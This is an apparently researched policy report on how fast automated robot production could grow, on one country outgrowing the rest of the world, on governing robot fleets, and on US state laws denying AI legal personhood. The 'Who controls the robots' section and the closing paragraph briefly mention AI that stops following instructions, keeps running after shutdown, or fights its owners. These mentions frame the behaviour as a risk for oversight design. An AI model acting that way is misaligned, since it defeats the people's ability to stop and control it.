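Davidson and Hadshar also extend their cost curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Depending on the curve, the number of robots would then double in a few days, a few hours or less than a second. This wide range is a good reason not to rely on curves from ordinary industries this far into the future.

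### Mining, energy and construction

A robot factory needs steel, electricity and buildings, and the industries that supply them need equipment of their own. Binder accounts for this with US input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder then calculates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with existing methods, using these tables and data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out.

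Binder adds the main obstacles one at a time. In the table below, each row also includes the obstacles above it.

| Added to the model | Doubling time, day-and-night work with normal downtime | Doubling time, no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free robot labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
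| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

The result is close to Davidson and Hadshar's one-year estimate if nearly all output goes into further growth. It isn't fully independent, because Binder helped suggest their method of comparing factories with what they produce. But it covers many more of the things that could go wrong, and none of the physical obstacles in the table comes close to stopping growth.

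Poorer metal ores make little difference because mining is only about 1% of output. Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, not counting construction delays and consumption. Binder agreed with a commenter on Binder's first post that four hours of storage was far too little.

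An economy that runs on solar power also can't grow faster than its panels can generate the energy used to make them, which takes about a year today. Binder has sketched much thinner panels that would last only a year but generate that energy in about ten days, even counting the energy needed for storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. The whole energy system might then double every ten days to a month, though this would require extremely fast construction and solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply at most about 3,000-fold, which is between eleven and twelve doublings.

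The figures in Binder's table apply to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services to grow that fast. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AI became capable of full automation, then another two to double again. Robots could multiply much faster than the economy as a whole during those first years, because they would start from a small base.

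Existing methods also suit human workers and would suit robots poorly. Factories could do without offices and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Some could return to older methods that needed more workers but less equipment. Binder thinks that with changes like these, an automated economy could double in four to eight months if it reinvested everything.

Cheaper robots alone would make much less difference. Binder finds that even if robots and the computing to run them cost ten times as much, the doubling time with normal downtime would rise only from about 11 months to 18, because most of the equipment in a fast-growing economy is other things, such as buildings and machine tools. The steady 20% reduction in doubling time therefore requires nearly everything in the supply chain to get cheaper, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge.

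### Work that robots can't do

Suppose robots can do 19 out of every 20 tasks. The people who used to do those 19 tasks could all move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of human workers. Binder uses this argument to show that a few tasks that robots can't do wouldn't prevent an industrial explosion, and expects AI to learn those tasks before the limit matters.

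A 20-fold increase is only a little over four doublings. Ten doublings would require that people do no more than about one task in a thousand. The argument also assumes that workers freed by automation can do the remaining tasks. This is plausible for loading lorries, but less so for adjusting the machines that make advanced computer chips, because few people know how to do that.

Chip production could limit growth even if robots can do all the work. Another commenter on Binder's first post thought advanced chip production could plausibly be the main bottleneck, because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips would be a small share of the equipment needed, but had not studied the problem in detail. Chips could still be the bottleneck at a small share of the cost, since a robot without a working chip is useless. Robots may be able to use older kinds of chips that are easier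 to make. In a later post, Binder accepts that chips, robots and other complex machinery could limit growth more than energy does.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judged in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast, but that high confidence in this was unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks. Binder's later analysis makes mines and ordinary construction look less likely to prevent such growth. It assumes full automation, so it can't show that full automation will happen. Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

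### Robot production in 2026

Robot production is growing quickly from a small base in some categories and slowly from a large one in others. Denain and Rivière estimate production in 2025 as follows:

| Kind of robot | Produced in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
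| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

These doubling times are for annual production, whereas Davidson and Hadshar model the total stock. The six-month figure for humanoids is also a poor guide to the future. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, because current models can't do much useful work. China accounted for 54% of industrial robot installations in a recent year, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*.

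Robot prices are already below some of the model's assumptions. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Neither price shows what a robot that could replace a factory worker would cost. If such a robot cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour, it could pay for itself in about six weeks.

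The supply of parts would limit a sudden expansion. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If manufacturers used the entire world supply of the scarcest types for humanoids, they could make about 500,000 robots a year. But reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

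Making ten million humanoids a year would also require about as much factory space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Building the plants would take roughly 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. A large industrial country could manage this, but building the plants and getting them working would take time. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

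Denain and Rivière think that if humanoid robots became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimate assumes that people still run the factories and excludes any help from robots building robots. On that schedule, the first million humanoids could exist by about 2030, even if the second stage of the industrial explosion had barely begun.

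## Governing an economy of automated factories

A country whose factories doubled their output every year could soon produce more than all other countries combined. This growth would need land, energy and raw materials on a scale that no planning authority has dealt with, and somebody would control a very large number of robots. Governments regulate how safe robots are and, increasingly, where they come from, but they pay little attention to how fast the number of robots grows.

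### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose world output is 100, and a country that produces a quarter of it starts doubling its output every year while output elsewhere grows by 3% a year.

| Years | Leading country | Rest of the world combined | Leader's output as a multiple of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 77 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 200 | 82 | 2.4 |
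| 4 | 400 | 84 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 800 | 87 | 9.2 |

About six weeks later, the leader produces ten times as much as everyone else put together, without invading anyone or breaking a treaty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether growth alone could provide one. A much smaller lead might be enough. In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The country in the table reaches twice the output of the rest of the world combined before the end of the third year.

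The example assumes that nobody else copies the leader for five years. If the others start doubling two years after the leader, the ratio stops rising at about 1.3. An eight-month head start, IFP's estimate of the American lead in AI models, would raise the leader's share of world output from 25% to only about 34%.

A lead would keep widening, though, if economies grew faster as they got bigger. Forethought models this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k determines how strongly size speeds up growth. If two trading blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is set so that the larger one initially grows 10% a year, they produce 120 and 60 after five years, and 600 and 100 after nine. The formula gives the larger bloc infinite output in year ten, so it can't describe a real economy for long, but it shows how a modest lead could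 become overwhelming even if both blocs follow the same growth path.

On this model, a country with a quarter of world output would fall behind if the other countries traded with one another. To avoid this, it would need more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would hurt because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country that expected its output to double every year might accept a year or two of economic damage.

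Stopping other countries from copying is much harder. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling advice to them. Workers in a German factory might use an American model to learn to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block American companies' most profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. The most likely version is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

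A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would get easier once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could get near them. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else. This is a good argument about designs that never leave a data centre, but a weaker one about robots, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

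### Whether authoritarian states would grow faster

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI but still achieve industrial dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that such states might reinvest more of their output and be more willing to ignore environmental rules. They can also overrule residents who object to a new factory and workers who object to losing their jobs.

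The share of output that is reinvested could matter most. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double in 20 months, while one that reinvested nearly everything would double in about a year. Over five years, the first would grow eightfold and the second 32-fold. But voters might not have to give up much to get the faster growth. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If they kept consuming the same amount, their consumption would fall to 40% of output after one doubling and 20% after two. Private companies would also have strong reasons to reinvest, since a company that didn't would soon be tiny compared with its competitors.

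How much permitting slows growth depends on whether it delays only the start or every new factory. At Binder's estimate of roughly one doubling a year, a single two-year delay at the start would put growth two doublings behind, or a factor of four. A delay for each new factory would lengthen every doubling. Democracies can shorten both kinds of delay, and in 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised chip factories from federal environmental review. Binder's estimate also comes from American data, so it reflects factories that already comply with American rules. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* describes the estimate as holding even under heavy regulation. But the data can't show how many factories the rules prevented.

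Control over workers would help most while AI is still directing human labour. Once robots take over the work, a strike would have little effect in either kind of country.

China has a large industrial lead over the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* counts 2,027,200 factory robots in China in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States, and puts China's electricity output at more than double America's. But it's hard to say how much of this lead comes from authoritarian rule. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* attributes China's strength in robotics to its manufacturing base, which makes superior batteries and actuators (the parts that move a robot's joints). It expects American robots to be smarter and safer. South Korea, a democracy, has long had more industrial robots per factory worker than any other large country.

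Open economies would also have more trading partners and probably better AI. The authoritarian advantage therefore looks plausible for the first few doublings and doubtful after that, though those early doublings could decide which countries lead.

### Pollution, land and energy

The first environmental conflict would be over fossil fuels, because Binder estimates that giving them up would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about a year to nearly two. After four years, a country's economy could be 16 times its original size if it burned coal, but only four times if it used solar power. A government that believed it was in a race would find that difference hard to accept, so limits on emissions would probably have to cover all the main rivals.

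Solar power would avoid most of the carbon emissions but need a lot of space. People now use energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so using a hundred times as much would take about 1% of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this would require less than 2% of oceans or deserts, but they seem to leave out the energy that panels lose. Panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover about 5% of the planet's surface, roughly the area of North America, or somewhat less if they were all in sunny places. If demand doubled every year, it would reach a hundred times today's level in less than seven years.

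Companies and countries might therefore rush to secure sites before others realised what they were worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention signing exclusive deals for land and building giant solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear and a structure would be hard to remove.

In the longer run, waste heat would become a pollutant. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees even with no greenhouse gases. That is about 5,000 times today's energy use, or a little over twelve doublings. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the planet anyway. A limit on waste heat could therefore wait, but emissions and land would need rules within the first few doublings.

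### Who controls the robots

A company that owned the mines, factories and robots needed to make more robots would depend much less on anyone else. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which private robot fleets reach this point by 2029. Governments feel threatened, the companies may be able to defend themselves with their robots, and legislatures can't agree on what to do. The dates look early given how few useful humanoid robots exist today, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a leading company could very quickly build an automated army from scratch during an industrial explosion.

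Governments would be dangerous owners too. Binder points out that rulers have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, which has helped keep rulers accountable. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. An open country could become less democratic while winning the industrial race.

People would need a reliable way to stop a fleet of robots that somebody had hacked or misused, or whose AI had stopped following instructions. The shutdown controls in the AI Kill Switch Act might not be enough, because a robot that carried its own copy of a model could keep working after the data centre was shut down. A single master switch would also be a tempting target, because whoever stole it could shut down a country's farms and power stations.

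Dividing large fleets into regional groups with separate controls could reduce both dangers. Any one of several authorities could order a group to stop, but assigning it a new kind of work, such as policing, would need approval from more than one. A government could write these rules into a licence for very large fleets. The hard part would be keeping essential services running when robots were stopped.

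### Safety and security law

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to replace an older directive in January 2027, requires manufacturers to show that a machine is safe before they sell it or put it into service. An independent body will have to assess certain safety systems that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The regulation also applies to companies that build machines for their own use, so a robot factory couldn't avoid it by keeping all its robots. But it deals with machines one at a time, so a million robots could each pass without any official having to consider what they would do together.

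*Embodied AI* (2025), a review of American, EU and British policy, finds that rules written for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles don't cover the full range of risks from AI with a physical body, including mass surveillance and economic disruption. It recommends mandatory testing and certification and clearer rules on liability. These would make individual robots safer and make it clearer whom victims can sue, but regulators would still need other information to anticipate an industrial explosion.

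American proposals have mostly been about China. In June, Rep. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced the GUARD Act with two colleagues. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) reports Moolenaar's claim that Chinese robots contain "backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage". The bill would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries, and would ban imports of any they judged too risky. According to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026), products the agencies failed to review within a year would automatically face restrictions.

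The Federal Communications Commission acted before Congress did, banning imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots in July, as CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) reports. The ban also covers power inverters, which convert electricity from solar panels into the form the grid uses. The same month, the House passed a bill to stop the US military from using Chinese robots, according to Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026).

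It's reasonable to worry that a foreign manufacturer could disable or redirect another country's robots. But the GUARD Act and the import ban don't cover robotic arms, and manufacturers made far more of those in 2025 than humanoids and four-legged robots combined. Neither measure limits what an American company could do with its own fleet of robots.

### Trade, planning and industrial policy

On October 28, President Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. He acted under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president impose tariffs after a Commerce Department investigation. EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026) reports that the proclamation sets no new tariff and gives officials 180 days to report on negotiations.

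Tariffs could slow American robot production before they helped it. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) reports that the United States imported about half its machine tools in 2025. No American company is confirmed to make grinders for small gears in volume, so a tariff that raised the price of those grinders would make new robot-gear factories more expensive until American suppliers appeared, which could take years. Tariffs can influence where growth happens, but they give a government no control over domestic factories that have started to multiply.

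Planning law applies more directly to growth, because factories need land, power and permits. In the United States, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects they fund or approve, and local governments make most land-use decisions. These decisions usually concern one project or area at a time, so a thousand factories could each seem acceptable even if their combined effect was not. A strict local authority also can't do much to limit the total. Binder expects that if one state's regulations drove the robots out, another state would take the factories and the profits.

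Industrial policy is mainly an attempt to make growth faster. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* describes China's approach as "grand steering", in which the state directs whole sectors, and includes factory robots among its targets. American subsidies for chip factories have a similar purpose. Neither government appears to have a plan for what to do if its policy succeeds so well that production doubles every year. Subsidies do give governments some bargaining power, since they could require recipients to report on production or keep an emergency shutdown system.

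### Possible preparations

Several published ideas could be extended to self-expanding production. The extensions in the last column are inferences from the problems above and would need much more work before anyone could enact them.

| Preparation | Published idea or existing measure | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Licence plates and an owner database for robots in public places | Quarterly reports on robots produced and how many go into making more robots |
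| If-then rule | A norm that growth should stay below about five times its 2023 pace | Audits that start when robot stocks double faster than a set rate |
| Sharing gains | A promise by rival powers to share the benefits if one of them wins | Foreign ownership of a fixed share of new automated factories |
| Component controls | Export controls on AI chips | Records of who buys precision gears, motors and magnets |

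Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* proposes licence plates so that people can find out who is responsible for a robot they meet in public, which would help after an accident. A register meant to measure industrial growth would also have to cover machines that never leave a factory. Brookings' older *The case for a federal robotics commission* proposes a body that would advise governments on robotics but, at least initially, have no power to regulate. That commission could sensibly keep such a register.

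Officials could check companies' reports against sales of parts. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision gears, so a company that bought a million gears could build 25,000 to 50,000 robots. If it reported only 5,000, inspectors would ask where the rest of the gears had gone. This check would work only while robots needed parts that were easy to trace.

An if-then rule needs a measure of how close production is to sustaining itself. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) uses a measure much like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each patient infects. Suppose a company has 100,000 robots that last five years, and their work produces 10,000 new robots a year. Each robot produces half a replacement over its lifetime, so the fleet would shrink without human workers. At 30,000 new robots a year, each robot produces one and a half replacements, and the fleet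 can grow by itself. A rule could require an outside audit when this number reaches 0.5, well before the fleet became self-sustaining.

Deciding how much production to credit to the robots is difficult. If people still do one essential task, the robots alone can produce nothing, even if they do 99% of the work. A regulator could use doubling time as a second trigger, because it's easier to measure. If the world's stock of industrial robots started doubling in three years instead of today's eight, that would be an early warning. The rule would need a minimum fleet size, because a company that goes from ten robots to twenty in a month poses no threat.

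An agreement to share gains could take only a small part of the winner's output. At the end of the example above, a tenth of the leader's output would nearly double what everyone else has. The hard part is making the winner keep its promise, as with any bargain that countries make before they know who will win. Ownership of factories might be easier to protect than a promise of future payments, especially if some of the factories were in the losing country.

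Members of a winning coalition would have their own reason to want such rules. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them cut off and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who might be in that next group would be wise to object to excluding the first 49. A coalition with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could hold it together, would have less to fear from such a split.

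Controls on key components would be the easiest measure to start, but governments might regret them. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China has a "chokehold" on magnets, batteries and other inputs that robots need. If the United States restricts chips, China can restrict magnets, and each side then has more reason to build a complete supply chain of its own. That would make the two countries less dependent on each other, so either could cut ties with less economic harm to itself.

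### The cost of slowing down

Rules on industrial growth would delay its benefits. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so the poorest people could gain a lot from fast growth if they received a share of it.

Small recurring slowdowns would also compound. Suppose an economy would otherwise double every 12 months, and a rule makes each doubling take 10% longer. After five years, the economy is 27% smaller than it would have been, and the percentage gap keeps growing. A single three-month delay at the start would make it about 16% smaller, and that percentage would stay the same. Governments should therefore prefer requirements that companies can meet once, such as approval of a standard factory design or an industrial zone, over a new review for every building.

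Rivalry is the harder objection. R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance, though it accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses. Binder thinks that even if the United States and China agreed to forgo automated factories, they would have to stop every other country from building them, and the temptation would never go away.

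This is a strong argument against a general limit on growth, at least until inspectors can detect cheating. It is a much weaker argument against registers and shutdown systems, which would slow a country's growth only slightly and would help its government keep control of its own companies. Limits on coal use or robot armies would be harder, because a country that accepted them alone could fall behind. Rivals would have to agree to those limits together, and each would need to be able to count the other's robots.

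## Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood

A company that owned a million robots would be a legal person, but the AI systems controlling the robots would be its property, however capable they were, because no court or legislature has made an AI system a legal person. Saudi Arabia came closest in 2017, when it announced, probably as a publicity stunt, that it had given citizenship to a humanoid robot named Sophia. Several American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons, and others are considering them.

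### How the law makes a person

Founders create a company, and with it a new legal person, by filing a short document with a government office and paying a fee. They don't have to show that the company can think or suffer. After that, the company can own a building, sign a lease, sue its suppliers and owe money in its own name. Humans normally act on its behalf, but the debts are the company's, so its owners usually lose no more than they invested.

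*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the two leading theories of legal personhood. Under the older one, anything with legal rights or duties is a person, so a ship or a city can be one. The other, from the legal scholar Visa Kurki, treats personhood as a bundle of separate powers and protections. An entity can have some of them without the rest, and it counts as a person if it has enough.

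| | Makes contracts | Is liable for harm | Owns property | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of sound mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Very young child | No | Generally not | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pet dog | No | No | Only through a trust | No |

Consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. Companies are legal persons without being conscious. Elephants are almost certainly conscious, but in 2022 New York's highest court refused to treat Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a person. American law once punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them nearly every protection that personhood brings. A legislature can therefore deny AI systems personhood without taking a view on whether they are conscious. It could also grant them some of the rights and duties of personhood for purely practical reasons.

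### What the state laws forbid

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go much further than any law now in force.

| State | Status | Operative words | What else AI may not have | Who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Nothing specified | Left to existing law |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Government may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Nothing specified | Left to existing law |
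| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | "Person" in state statutes "does not include artificial intelligence" | Nothing specified | Left to existing law |
| Ohio | Proposed | AI may not "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits" | Marriage, property, company office | Humans |

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* says that companies and cities remain persons. Utah's law is broader. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, so the state can't treat an AI system like a company either. The prohibition covers courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature. Tennessee's law, which passed the House 93–2 according to FastDemocracy, only changes a definition.

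According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, Ohio's HB 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and bar them from being a spouse or domestic partner, or an officer, director or manager of a company. BitDegree's *Ohio Seeks to Keep AI Out of Marriage, Business, and Law* adds that the bill would stop AI from owning property and make humans responsible for any harm it caused. In April 2026, the Ohio House still listed the bill in committee. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026.

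The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. That total includes North Dakota, but according to Liebman, legislators there removed the ban from their bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person". Missouri's bill resembles Ohio's and would also bar AI from marrying, holding corporate roles or owning property, Fox News reports. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94–2 in March, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) noted in April that the bill had since received a "do pass" report.

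### Why legislators want these laws

The early laws were mostly about animals and rivers. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, told colleagues that farming businesses had raised the issue because they feared livestock would be granted personhood. The first draft denied personhood to "animals", which arguably included humans, and Nichols corrected it within a week or so. The sponsor of Utah's law objected to environmentalists using personhood as a weapon. In Washington state, a bill introduced after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights would deny personhood to AI, along with weather and astronomical objects.

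The newer bills are about AI, and their sponsors mainly worry that companies will blame their machines. Thad Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, told News From The States that courts must hold the human responsible and not "some machine that somebody hid behind." Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, also wants to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents. He says in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and chatbots that people had tried to enter as candidates for office.

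In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for wrong advice its website's chatbot had given a customer about discounted fares. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ordered it to pay the customer about C$800. It didn't need a special law to do so. The state laws that deny AI systems personhood guard against a court or legislature deciding that a chatbot really is a separate legal entity, which hasn't happened yet.

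Pope Leo XIV made a similar argument on October 30, in a speech to AI scientists at the Vatican. He warned that giving AI systems rights or personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and could leave victims facing "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that these systems feel neither joy nor pain, according to Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026). The worry about responsibility would apply even if they could suffer, because a company could use their personhood to avoid responsibility just as easily.

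The Idaho, Utah and Tennessee laws that deny AI personhood also don't settle which person or organisation should pay when an AI system causes harm. If a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour, the patient might sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer, and each might blame the others.

Some sponsors also have religious reasons. When asked how anyone could be sure AI would never have inner experience, Claggett answered "imago dei", the belief that humans bear God's image. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* argues that denying AI personhood is in tension with declaring embryos to be people, as these states have also done. If an embryo's potential is what counts, it argues, AI might have potential too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an embryo may itself grow into a child, whereas a company usually replaces an AI model with a different one.

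### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament considered the opposite approach in February 2017, when it voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on robots and civil law. In the resolution, Parliament asked the European Commission to consider options that included eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Members worried that once robots learned from experience, victims would struggle to prove that a manufacturer or owner was at fault.

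Personhood alone wouldn't have helped those victims. Suppose a delivery robot does €100,000 of damage. If the robot is legally a person but owns nothing, it can't pay the victim. Requiring someone to insure the robot for €200,000 would cover the damage whether or not the robot is a person. The same resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which would have compensated victims without making robots legal persons.

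More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in April 2018. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they argued that corporate personhood was a poor model for robots because humans represent and direct a company. The European Commission never proposed the status, and in 2019 its expert group on liability found no need for it. Parliament itself said in 2020 that AI systems should not have legal personality. The EU has since made it easier to sue manufacturers instead. A 2024 directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for defects without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

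### A company with no members

The open letter assumed that a company always has humans behind it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, had already argued that American law doesn't require this. Bayern's method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are its "members" and whose rules are in a contract called an operating agreement:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
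2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers money to the company, and perhaps the AI system too.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The AI system is still not a person, but it can now buy, sell and sue through one.

This method may not work. Idaho, Utah and many other states base their rules on a model law under which an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, doubts that the method gives AI anything like personhood. Bayern has also suggested having two companies own each other, so that neither is ever without a member.

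If Bayern is right, the state bans would do little to stop it. Idaho forbids giving personhood to AI, but here the legal person is the company, and Idaho's law expressly protects entities that the state recognised before July 2022. This presumably means kinds of entity, including companies, since otherwise newer companies would lose the protection. In Utah, somebody could argue that a court enforcing the company's contracts would be recognising personhood in the AI system, but that seems a stretch because the rights would belong to the company. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey that calls on Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies run by AI.

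Ohio's bill has a better chance, since it would bar AI from serving as a manager. But the founder could appoint a human manager whose only job was to carry out the system's instructions. The founder could also form the company in another state, because American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. Wyoming already allows software to share in the management of one type of LLC.

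The method could also protect the founder in the way the sponsors fear. Suppose the founder puts $1 million into the company and the AI system's decisions cause $5 million of harm. The victims can collect at most $1 million from the company. They could still sue the founder for setting it up carelessly, or the developer for selling a defective product, but they would have to find them and prove the case. An ordinary company with a human owner offers much of the same protection. A legislature that cared mainly about blame would do more good by requiring every AI-run company to name a responsible human and carry enough insurance.

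### If evidence of sentience appeared

The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question of AI personhood permanently. None of them has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. The Review accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that some AI system would have inner experience within a decade.

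Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood are ordinary statutes, so a later majority can repeal them. That includes Utah's, since one legislature can't stop the next from changing ordinary law. Denying personhood is also easier to reverse than granting it. If a state let AI systems own property and later wanted to reverse that decision, it would have to take the property from owners who could hire lawyers to fight the seizure.

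Repeal could still come late. The AI systems it would help couldn't vote or sue in their own names, and few politicians will want to reopen a question that their colleagues settled by a vote of 94–2. Some state legislatures meet for only a few months every other year, which is a long time to wait if AI is changing ten times as fast as usual. The early rules could also shape opinion in the meantime. The Regulatory Review compares them to a 1996 law that stopped the Centers for Disease Control from using its funding to promote gun control. The law did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, because the AI laws don't restrict a research agency's funding.

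The Regulatory Review proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. At a minimum, it proposes a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, finds that understanding of AI minds has materially changed. The expiry date looks more dependable, because scientists may never agree on a test for sentience and so the finding needed to start a review might never come. Another option is to follow Britain's 2022 law on animal sentience, which lists the animals it covers but lets a minister add more without a new act of Parliament.

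States might be able to protect AI systems from mistreatment without repealing the laws that deny them personhood. American law protects animals from cruelty without making them persons, and Idaho or Tennessee could probably do the same for AI. Utah's position is less clear, because granting an AI system even one right might count as personhood under the state's definition. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) called the Utah law vague and unconstitutional, but a trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 without ruling on those arguments.

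Ohio's bill would create the biggest obstacle because it declares AI systems nonsentient as well as denying them legal personhood. A judge with strong evidence that an AI system was suffering would still have to treat it as nonsentient. Claggett's aim of holding humans responsible doesn't require the declaration, and legislators could delete it while keeping every rule on liability, marriage, property and company office.

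## Proposals to give AI systems property, contract and welfare rights

There are two reasons to give AI systems rights. Some may become digital minds, whose interests would matter for their own sake. Rights might also protect people, because an AI system that can earn and keep money has less reason to fight its owners. This safety argument applies whether or not the system feels anything, so a law declaring AI nonsentient wouldn't refute it.

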